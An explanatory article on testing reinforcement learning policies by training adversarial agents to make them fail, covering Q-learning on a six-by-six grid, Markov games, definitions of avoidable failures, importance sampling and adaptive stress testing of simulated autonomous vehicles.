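# Finding failures of reinforcement learning policies with adversarial agents, and repairing them by reward shaping

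## Policies, Q-learning and the grid world used as the example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. Researchers have trained policies to play backgammon, steer vehicles and move robot arms. Such a policy can do well in ordinary tests and still fail in a situation that was rare during training, and in a car or an aircraft even one such failure may be unacceptable. Some researchers therefore look for failures by training a second agent to cause them, then try to remove them by changing what the first agent earns reward for.

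Policies and Q-learning are easiest to understand on a problem small enough to check by hand, such as the 36-cell grid in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021). One agent has to cross the grid from corner to corner while another gets in its way.

### The grid and its rewards

The grid has six rows and six columns, and each cell is labelled (row, column). The agent starts in the upper left cell, (0,0), and has to reach the lower right cell, (5,5). At each step it moves one cell right, up, down or left. A move onto any cell other than the goal gives a reward of −1, the move onto the goal gives +100, and a collision with the other agent gives −100. An episode, or one complete attempt, ends when the agent reaches the goal, collides with the other agent or has taken 100 steps. Reaching the step limit brings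 no extra penalty.

The goal lies five rows down and five columns across, and each move covers at most one row or column, so reaching it takes at least ten moves. In a ten-move episode, the first nine moves end on ordinary cells and give a reward of −1 each, and the tenth gives 100. The highest possible total is therefore 100 − 9 = 91. There are 252 routes of this length (the number of ways to order five moves down and five moves right), all with the same total reward. One step away from the goal adds two moves, the step itself and another to make up the lost distance, and lowers the total to 89. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues report the same value, 91, as the mean reward at the end of training for an agent facing a simple patrolling opponent.

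In a failing episode, an agent that wanders for 100 steps without meeting anyone earns −100. An agent that collides on its first move also earns −100, if the collision penalty replaces the usual −1. The sum of the rewards is then the same for an immediate crash and a long, safe, pointless walk. Whether the agent is indifferent between the two also depends on the discount factor, which is part of the formal description of the problem.

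That description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the states: the current state and action must settle the probabilities of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. On the grid without an opponent, the state is the agent's cell, there are four actions, and every probability is 0 or 1. (The 100-step limit is a small exception, since the cell alone does not show how much time is left.)

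The agent's objective is the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A discount factor of 1 gives the plain sum of rewards, which *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) notes is allowed when the task breaks up into episodes. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the return from the start cell from 91 to about 32.6 for the ten-move episode, and from 89 to about 24.5 for a twelve-move episode. It also changes how the two failures compare. With γ = 1, wandering for a hundred steps is as bad as colliding on the first move, since both give a return of −100. With γ = 0.9, the collision still gives −100, but wandering gives only about −10 because most of its penalties lie far in the future.

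A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

### Q-values and the Q-learning update

Someone who knows p can compute an optimal policy directly, but p is usually unknown, so the agent has to learn from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, does this with a table that has one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry Q(s, a), or Q-value, is an estimate of the discounted future reward of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For the empty grid, the table has 36 × 4 = 144 entries.

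The correct entries, written Q\*, satisfy an equation that ties each one to its successors:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) · (r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′))

The sum runs over all possible next states and rewards, and the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′. This is one form of the Bellman equation. In words, a move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best move after it. Q-learning nudges the table towards this condition one experience at a time. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the agent makes the change

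Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The expression in the outer brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the move's value and the old estimate in the table, and α sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. The function p no longer appears because the environment supplies s′ and r with the right frequencies, so the agent does not need to know those frequencies.

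Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent stands on (5,4), just left of the goal, and moves right. It receives 100 and the episode ends, so there is no next move to count. The entry becomes 0 + 0.5 × (100 − 0) = 50. In a later episode, the agent moves right from (5,3) to (5,4) for the first time. That move earns −1, but the best entry at (5,4) is now 50, so the move's entry becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 50 − 0) = 22. The agent then moves onto the goal again, and the first entry rises from 50 to 75. With enough repetitions, the two entries approach their correct values, 100 and −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. The effect of the goal's reward spreads backwards in this way, at first by one cell per episode. If the agent took the same ten-move route every time, the reward would first affect an entry at the start cell in the tenth episode.

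The same formula applies to collisions. If the entry for moving right from (5,3) has reached 89 and the agent then hits someone on (5,4), the entry drops to 89 + 0.5 × (−100 − 89) = −5.5. One collision is enough to make the agent prefer another route, at least until it tries the move again.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, each value is stored separately, as in a table, and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. Tables only work for small problems. When there are too many states to list, programs approximate the values with a function such as a neural network. *Learning to Play* (2026), in its summary of the field, says that success then depends on how well the approximation generalises.

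Because the agent must keep trying every action, it cannot always take the one with the highest Q-value. The usual solution is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-valued one. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, a random pick is the highest-valued action a quarter of the time, so the agent takes that action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. If the highest-valued actions form a route of ten moves, the agent follows the whole route without deviating only about 46 per cent of the time.

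A collision rate measured during training includes both collisions caused by faults in the policy and collisions caused by random exploration. In cliff walking, a standard textbook exercise with nearly the same rewards as the grid, the agent receives −1 per step and −100 for stepping off a cliff that runs alongside the shortest route. Q-learning finds the correct values for that route, but the agent keeps falling off during training because one random move is enough. The falls stop when exploration is turned off.

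Exploration also covers the grid unevenly. Once the agent has settled on a route, most updates go to the cells along it. The agent reaches cells far from the route only after a run of random moves, so their Q-values stay inaccurate. This barely affects the average reward, since the agent is almost never in those cells. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in the early 1990s, may well have chosen badly in a large share of all possible positions and still played superbly, because strong players never reach those positions. An opponent who could steer the game into them would then have faced a much weaker program.

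### A second agent on the grid

Suppose first that the second agent follows a fixed rule. One opponent in the grid study patrols back and forth over cells (5,4), (4,4) and (4,5). The first and last are the only cells that border the goal, so the agent has to get its timing right. The patrol repeats every four steps. If the state includes the patrol's place in that cycle as well as the agent's own cell, the problem is an MDP again, with at most 36 × 4 = 144 states instead of 36, and Q-learning works as before. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) states the general rule that the environment is Markovian and single-agent algorithms suffice against opponents that do not learn, even ones that act partly at random.

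Nouwou Mindom and colleagues ran one version in which the agent observes only its own cell and another in which it also observes the neighbouring cells. The agent cannot see the whole state in either version, since a patrol out of sight could be anywhere in its cycle and a patrol seen on (4,4) could be heading either way. It therefore has to work with averages. For example, the move from (5,3) to (5,4) is worth 89 when the way is clear. If an opponent occupies (5,4) one in five times the agent steps there, the average outcome is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 89 = 51.2. With a small learning rate, the Q-value settles close to that average because the opponent's behaviour does not change.

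An opponent that learns changes the environment's probabilities. If it earns reward for collisions, it will learn to spend more time where the agent tends to pass. When it occupies (5,4) on half of those occasions, the correct value of the move falls from 51.2 to −5.5. The agent switches to another approach, the opponent follows, and the agent's table is again out of date. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the same cycle with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player leans towards paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first reacts to that, and so on, possibly without end. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, so it does not guarantee convergence here. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that learns as if it were alone may fail to converge,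 though in practice the results are sometimes good enough.

The framework for this case, the Markov game, came from game theory, and Littman (1994) brought it into machine learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov game has a set of states, and each agent has its own set of actions and reward function. The next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions, and each agent's reward can depend on them too. An MDP is a Markov game with one agent.

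Every MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but a Markov game may have no deterministic optimal policy, and often no policy is best against all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has noticed it, so the safest policy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. Littman concentrated on two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and judged a policy by how well it does against the opponent that is worst for it.

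Littman tested this on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. He trained a policy with ordinary Q-learning for a million steps against a random opponent, and it won 99.4 per cent of its games against such an opponent. He then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The policy won none of some 5,500 games against the challenger. A policy trained against a copy of itself with Littman's variant of Q-learning, which maximises the worst-case result, still won 37.5 per cent of its games against its own challenger. Littman attributed the first policy's collapse largely to determinism, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The tables were tiny by later standards, but the drop from 99.4 per cent to 0 is the reason to test a policy against an opponent trained to beat it. Training such an opponent is also mathematically simple, because it faces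 an ordinary MDP once the first policy is frozen.

The six-by-six grid with two learners is a Markov game in which each state is a pair of cells, giving 36 × 36 = 1,296 states. The game is not zero-sum, because the opponent earns 100 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so it loses nothing when the agent reaches the goal. Since the opponent also earns 0 when the agent times out, its reward encourages it to cause collisions but no other kind of failure.

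Making a learned policy safer in such a setting takes three steps. The first is to find its failures, for example by training an adversary against it. The second is to repair the policy by changing the reward or the way the agent picks its actions. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds a term to the reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The third is to test the repaired policy, for instance by computing the probability that it still collides, or that it reaches the goal within 100 steps.

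## What counts as a failure case

A failure case is a specific start state and sequence of events in which the tested policy breaks a stated requirement. For example, the agent stands on (5,3), the patrol is on (4,4) and heading down, the agent moves right, and both arrive on (5,4). Anyone can replay this case, but "the agent tends to crash near the goal" is too vague to replay. The requirement must be stated first, because an agent that wanders for 100 steps without colliding or reaching the goal meets the requirement "do not collide" but fails "reach the goal within 100 steps".

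How likely a failure is, whether it was avoidable, and who was at fault are separate questions. A failure is avoidable if some other policy, with the same sensors and actuators, would have succeeded. A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping addresses all three questions when it requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) points out that the regulation does not quantify "foreseeable" or "preventable", so developers and authorities can interpret it differently.

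Suppose a car is waiting at a red light behind a lorry, with traffic on both sides, and another car hits it from behind at 30 metres per second. This is a failure case because the waiting car has collided. The collision was unavoidable, because the waiting car had nowhere to go, and the other driver was at fault. If there were an empty side street in place of the lorry and the waiting car had a rear-facing radar, a policy that used the radar might have moved the car out of the way in time. The failure may then have been avoidable, but the other driver would still be entirely at fault.

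A collision with a pedestrian who steps out too late is harder to classify. Suppose a car is travelling at 11.2 metres per second (about 40 km/h) and can brake at 6.5 m/s² when a pedestrian appears from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. Even with no reaction time, the car needs 11.2² / (2 × 6.5) ≈ 9.6 metres to stop. If the case starts when the pedestrian appears, braking cannot prevent the collision. If it starts ten seconds earlier, a policy that slowed to 8 metres per second before passing the van would have needed only 4.9 metres and stopped in time. Whether the collision is avoidable depends on the start state, so any claim about avoidability needs to specify it.

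The definition also accepts any other policy that would have succeeded, even one that brakes hard for no reason at exactly the right second. Researchers therefore usually compare the tested policy with a fixed physical rule or a model of a sensible driver.

### Rules for avoidability, fault and likelihood

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a physical rule. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any instant in the two seconds before it, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance, v²/(2 × 6.5) plus a margin of 1.5 metres. Read literally, this rule gets both of the cases above wrong. A stationary car has a stopping distance of 1.5 metres, so being rammed from behind counts as avoidable if the car has 2 metres free in front of it. The pedestrian case also counts as avoidable, because the road was clear a second before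 the pedestrian appeared. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are heuristic and that the result is weak evidence of a correctable fault. In their simulations, 39.80 per cent of collisions counted as avoidable in one set-up and 80.27 per cent in another with a different speed policy for the tested car.

Physical rules like this one leave out what the car could detect. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) considers only detection, and calls a collision avoidable if both the camera and the laser scanner had detected the other road user in at least 90 per cent of the 60 frames before impact. This satisfies the "same sensors" part of the definition, but a car can detect a pedestrian and still be unable to stop.

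A model driver combines the two. The lane-keeping regulation sets the threshold by the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to cause collisions that such a driver would have avoided, then checked the results against three reference models. The regulation's model would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions, a Japanese model 79.7 per cent, and a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of driving rules, 97.1 per cent. All three would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and 2.2 per cent were unavoidable for all three. Whether the remaining collisions, about 24 per cent, count as avoidable depends on the model used.

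Xiao and colleagues attribute a collision to the tested system when the reference driver would have avoided it, so they use avoidability as a proxy for fault. The side-street example shows why this is only an approximation. Under RSS, which was written with fault in mind, a road user is responsible if they did not respond as the rules require once the situation became dangerous. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, object that excluding cases where the car is not at fault involves subjective judgements and possible logical inconsistency, and needs a specification that grows combinatorially.

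Likelihood is easier to determine, given enough data. De Gelder and Op den Camp count how often a type of situation occurs per hour of driving and estimate how details such as speeds and gaps vary. They then choose a range of details wide enough that the car encounters something outside it only at a small, tolerated rate per hour. Data cannot determine this rate, so it has to be chosen. If other cars cut in five times an hour and the tolerated rate is once in 1,000 hours, the range has to include all but one in 5,000 cut-ins. Anything inside the range counts as reasonably foreseeable.

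### Why random testing misses rare failures

Looking for failures by running the policy in randomly drawn situations and counting them takes many episodes when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth releasing only if it fails less than once in 10⁸ miles, and showing that takes at least about 10⁸ miles of driving. More generally, showing that a failure rate is below ε takes at least about 1/ε episodes.

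The exact number depends on the confidence required. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This is 5 per cent when np is about 3, so after n clean runs one can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a thousand clean episodes on the grid, one can say with the same confidence that the agent fails less than 0.3 per cent of the time, and the car company actually needs 300 million clean miles. The rule assumes that the test situations come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the policy stays the same throughout, so strictly speaking every software update restarts the count.

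Measuring a small failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. The relative error of a failure count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻ʳ, collecting that many takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs, a figure that *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also gives.

Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated humanoid standing, using a little under 300,000 episodes. The trained agent fell over about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would show no failure about 91 per cent of the time. Even a test of 300,000 episodes, longer than the training run, would show none about 6.5 per cent of the time.

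### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

One solution, from 2018, was to learn in advance which start states are dangerous. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x. If we knew f, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the start state where f is highest. But learning f takes many examples of failure, and the finished agent almost never fails.

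Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, though, and the training run has already recorded their failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the start state and a description of the agent at that time, such as how far it was through training and how much it explored at random. To find failures of the finished agent, they drew a random batch of start states, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. This adversary only picks the start state, whereas others act throughout the episode.

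The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails, using importance sampling. The tester draws dangerous start states more often than they really occur and gives each failure less weight to compensate. If start state x has probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the test, a failure from it counts as p(x)/q(x).

Suppose 1 per cent of start states are hard, the agent fails in 1 per cent of episodes that begin there, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random episodes would contain one failure on average. If the tester instead draws hard starts half the time, about 5,000 episodes begin from hard starts and about 50 of them fail. Each failure is given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the weighted total is about 1, and dividing by 10,000 episodes gives about 1 in 10,000. The estimate is the same on average but is based on about 50 failures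 instead of one.

A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as the tester has some chance of drawing every start state that can occur and lead to failure. If the easy starts did fail occasionally and the tester drew them only once in a thousand episodes, each such failure would count as 990. Most estimates would then be somewhat too low, and a few would be far too high. Uesato and colleagues proved that the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), so they sampled that way, using the learned f in place of the true one.

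They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. For the car, the start state was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall was a failure.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor (median of five agents) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
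| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding one failure was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The gain in hours was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random search, compared with 6 minutes with the predictor plus 70 minutes of training, so the predictor was about 61 times faster overall. The estimates in the lower half of the table hold with 95 per cent confidence. The savings for these estimates are only 14-fold and 34-fold because an estimate has to cover all failures, while a search can stop after finding one.

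A much simpler method also did fairly well: rerunning the start states that had caused failures in training, most recent first. It found a humanoid failure after a median of 10,000 episodes. However, one agent no longer failed from any of those states but still failed from others.

This method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. The predictor only has to rank start states correctly by how likely the agent is to fail from them, so the search works just as well if the finished agent fails a thousand times less often from every state. But if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker agents never did, the predictor has no examples of those failures to learn from, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption seems less safe after a repair, which is meant to remove the old failures and may well introduce new ones that are absent from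 the training records.

Later work on estimating failure rates has dealt with the shortage of failures in other ways. Norden and colleagues used a continuous score, such as the smallest distance to another car, and moved towards failure in stages. A one-in-a-million event then becomes a chain of six one-in-ten events, each easy to estimate. They applied this to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles with about a hundredth of the usual number of simulations. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, make their own weaker version of a language model by altering its weights until the rare output becomes common, then sample from it and reweight the samples. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training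 included. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

Yang and colleagues also note that training the altered model to produce the event can make it repeat a few easily found versions, so the estimate misses the rest. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the same problem in simulated racing and aircraft control. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee.

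### Searching for the most likely failure

A developer may want to see the most likely failure rather than know the overall failure rate. Adaptive stress testing aims to find that failure. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system and have since applied it to cars and, in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), to maritime systems. An adversary controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as how pedestrians move and how much noise the sensors add. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) state the adversary's objective as maximising the probability of the whole course of events, provided that it ends in a failure.

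Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, so the adversary receives:

- 0 when the run reaches a failure;
- a large penalty when the run ends without one, often larger the further the run was from failing;
- log P(a) at every other step, where P(a) is the probability of the disturbance a that the adversary chose.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure run has the highest total. Suppose one crash needs ten disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5, and another needs one disturbance with a probability of 0.001 and nine with a probability of 0.9. The totals are about −6.9 and −7.9, so the adversary scores higher with ten mildly unusual disturbances than with one very rare disturbance and nine common ones. The probability of the most likely failure path is an upper bound for any other single failure path. It does not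 bound the overall failure rate, because the probabilities of many less likely paths can add up to more.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) used an adversary to test a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The driving policy ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the adversary found collisions with pedestrians who moved in quickly from the kerb. This result is useful because a policy that watched the kerb might have slowed down.

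Many results were less useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tended to return unavoidable failures, and the same ones repeatedly. The failures tended to be unavoidable because the reward ignores what the car could have done differently, and a pedestrian needs hardly any unlikely movements to walk into a stopped car, but many more to get hit by a careful one. They tended to repeat because the reward doesn't favor variety, so once the adversary has found one good path, nothing pushes it to look for another.

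Corso and colleagues separately tested two changes to the adversary's reward. One was meant to find failures that were the car's fault. They used RSS to mark each time step as a proper or improper response by the car, and counted a collision as a failure only if the share of improper responses was above a threshold. They then sampled 1,000 runs each from an adversary trained with the original reward and one trained with the new reward. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. Under the new reward, the car responded improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian.

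To get more variety, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. With two cars and two pedestrians, the original reward produced 25 failures, all caused by a pedestrian approaching a stopped car. With the bonus, 15 of the 25 failures were still caused by a pedestrian, but in 4 a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 one car followed another too closely. Rewarding variety alone does not remove unavoidable failures, and they left combining the two changes for future work.

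The RSS version also misses some failures, because it applies only once a collision is imminent. By this standard, a car that drives past a parked van too fast and then brakes as hard as it can has done nothing improper. The case where the pedestrian steps out too late would be excluded from the results, although a slower policy would have avoided the collision.

These problems persist in more recent work. *Dynasto* (2026) uses a similar filter, giving a final bonus only for collisions that meet criteria written in temporal logic. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial truck's driving software, with no reward term for fault or variety. Another vehicle cut into the truck's lane while the adversary distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Random testing found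 no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.15 per cent under that model of sensor noise. The trained adversary caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 episodes. That figure measures the adversary's skill, not how often the truck would crash in service.

The collisions that adaptive stress testing found all followed a similar pattern, and they were not the most likely ones. Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce dangerous sensor noise. It caused collisions in only about 3 per cent of its episodes, but they were more varied and far more probable, with an average log-probability of about −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. So on a realistic system, adaptive stress testing can fail to find the most likely failures, probably because it converges on the first failure it finds.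 Of nine collisions that the diffusion model caused, four could have been avoided only by braking harder than 7 m/s², which was more than the truck could do. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

### Whether an unavoidable failure tells a developer anything

Corso and colleagues call unavoidable failures unhelpful to engineers who want to know where the car should have behaved differently. Spelled out, the argument for ignoring them is roughly this:

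1. Developers look for failures in order to improve the policy.
2. If a failure is unavoidable, every other policy with the same sensors and actuators would have failed too.
3. A failure that every policy shares gives no indication of how to improve this one.
4. Unavoidable failures therefore tell developers nothing.

An unavoidable failure is by definition one where every other policy would also have failed, but someone still has to establish that a given failure is unavoidable. The reference drivers in the study by Xiao and colleagues disagreed about roughly a quarter of the collisions, and the pedestrian case changes category depending on the start state. A developer who discards every failure that a rule labels unavoidable will discard some real faults.

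A shared failure can also give some indication of how to improve. In the pedestrian case, a car that brakes fully over the 8 metres hits the pedestrian at about 4.6 metres per second, and a car that does not brake hits them at 11.2. Both fail the requirement "do not collide", but the difference in speed may decide whether the pedestrian survives. The developer could add a requirement about impact speed that only the braking policy would meet.

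Failures that no policy could avoid can still be useful to developers, who also choose the sensors and brakes and decide where the system may operate. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include particular roads, weather and times of day. If a car has many unavoidable collisions on narrow streets lined with parked vans, no change to the policy will prevent them at the current speed, but the developer can lower the car's speed limit there or keep it off those streets. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists finding regions where a system can operate safely among the uses of failure search.

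I think this reply is right only for unavoidable failures that are likely enough to matter. Another driver can ram a stationary car on any road, so a single example is no reason to avoid a particular road. The developer needs to know where such failures are more common, and an adversary's results do not show this, because the adversary causes the failures on purpose. For instance, the reference drivers avoided a smaller share of the collisions that Xiao and colleagues generated at roundabouts than of those in the main urban tests. Under the regulation's model, the shares were 57.5 and 88.7 per cent. That is a reason to examine roundabouts more closely, but it would take real traffic data to show that they are more dangerous.

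A failure is useful for repairing the policy only if the agent could have avoided it at some point in the episode. Suppose that once the agent enters a certain cell, an opponent on the grid will catch it whichever way it moves. All four Q-values there fall towards −100, so the agent learns nothing about which move to make from that cell. But the low values also spread back to earlier states, so the agent learns not to enter the cell. If the episode begins in that cell, there is no earlier choice to correct, and training on it is wasted effort.

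## Training an adversary to make a policy fail

The adversary in adaptive stress testing controls everything random in the simulation, but an adversary can also be a single ordinary participant, such as another car. In both cases, looking for failures is itself a reinforcement learning problem.

### The adversary's decision problem

Setting up this problem takes five steps:

1. Freeze the tested policy, so that it no longer learns or explores.
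2. Treat the frozen policy as part of the environment.
3. Choose what the adversary observes and which actions it can take.
4. Choose a reward that is high when the tested policy fails.
5. Train the adversary, and keep every episode that ends in failure as a failure case.

Exploration has to stop because the adversary would otherwise earn reward for collisions that came from the tested policy's own random moves.

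The second step has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the frozen policy takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s), and p(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of reaching s′ if the adversary takes action a at the same time. For the adversary, the probability of reaching s′ is then

p_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · p(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the tested policy's actions b. Suppose the agent on the grid stands on (5,3), and its frozen policy moves right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1. An adversary on (4,4) can move down to (5,4), which causes a collision with probability 0.9, or left to (4,3), which causes one with probability 0.1. If a collision earns 100 and there is no second chance, the Q-values of these moves are 90 and 10.

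The adversary can learn such values by trial and error without knowing π or p, so the method also works on a system whose internals the tester cannot see. Since π is fixed, the probabilities are too, and the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, as Littman's challengers did. This holds only if s includes everything the tested policy's choice depends on. A policy with memory may act differently in two situations that look identical to the adversary.

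An adversary can instead tamper with what the tested policy observes. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, did this to simulated driving policies. At each step, their adversary chooses whether to attack and which action to push the car towards. An algorithm then uses the policy network's gradients to find a small change to the car's observations that makes that action more likely. A crash shows that the policy is sensitive to false observations, but the same policy might have handled the situation well with correct ones.

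Training a policy and its adversary at the same time is closer to repairing the policy than to testing it. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, contrast their tests with earlier work that trained a controller alongside a disturber to make the controller more robust. Because the controller keeps changing during such training, a failure found halfway through may no longer exist at the end. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a highway policy, froze it, trained an adversary against it, and only then trained a new policy against the adversary.

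### A lead car that causes rear-end collisions

Kuutti and colleagues put two simulated cars on a straight highway. A neural network drove the rear car and tried to keep a time headway of 2 seconds (the distance to the front car divided by the rear car's speed). The adversary drove the front car and tried to make the rear car run into it. They tested two existing networks for the rear car, one trained to imitate examples of driving and the other trained by reinforcement learning.

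The adversary observed the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the headway. Every 40 milliseconds it chose its own acceleration, between −6 and 2 m/s². An episode lasted five minutes, or 7,500 decisions, unless a collision ended it earlier. Road friction varied at random between episodes, and neither car could observe it.

The training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, uses two networks. The actor outputs a mean and a variance, and the algorithm draws the acceleration from the normal distribution that they define. The critic estimates V(s), the discounted reward to expect from state s. After n steps, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

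A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

This difference is called the advantage. The algorithm makes the first action more likely in that state if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current state at 50. The front car brakes, receives a reward of 2, and reaches a state with an estimated value of 70. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 2 + 0.99 × 70 − 50 = 21.3, so braking becomes more likely.

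The reward at each step was min(1/headway, 100). A headway of 2 seconds gives 0.5, half a second gives 2, and anything below a hundredth of a second gives 100. The cap is needed because 1/headway grows without limit as the headway approaches zero. If the follower stays 2 seconds behind indefinitely, the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. One step at the cap gives 100, so the adversary gets more reward from causing a crash than from being followed normally. However, a follower that stayed half a second behind indefinitely would give 200 without any crash, because the reward measures closeness, which is related to failure but not the same.

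Kuutti and colleagues trained five adversaries for each network in each of four speed ranges. Each adversary trained for 2,500 episodes, for a total of 100,000 episodes.

| Speed range of the front car | Collisions per run, imitation-learned network | Collisions per run, reinforcement-learned network |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

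Of the 11,243 collisions, 11,227 involved the imitation-learned network and 16 involved the reinforcement-learned one. Both networks had trained with speeds between 17 and 30 metres per second. The imitation-learned network often failed even within that range, while the reinforcement-learned network failed only when the front car could go faster.

The collisions also showed that the imitation-learned network kept accelerating whenever the headway was above 2 seconds, even if the front car was already braking and the gap was closing fast. The adversary learned to pull away, wait until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, and then brake as hard as it could.

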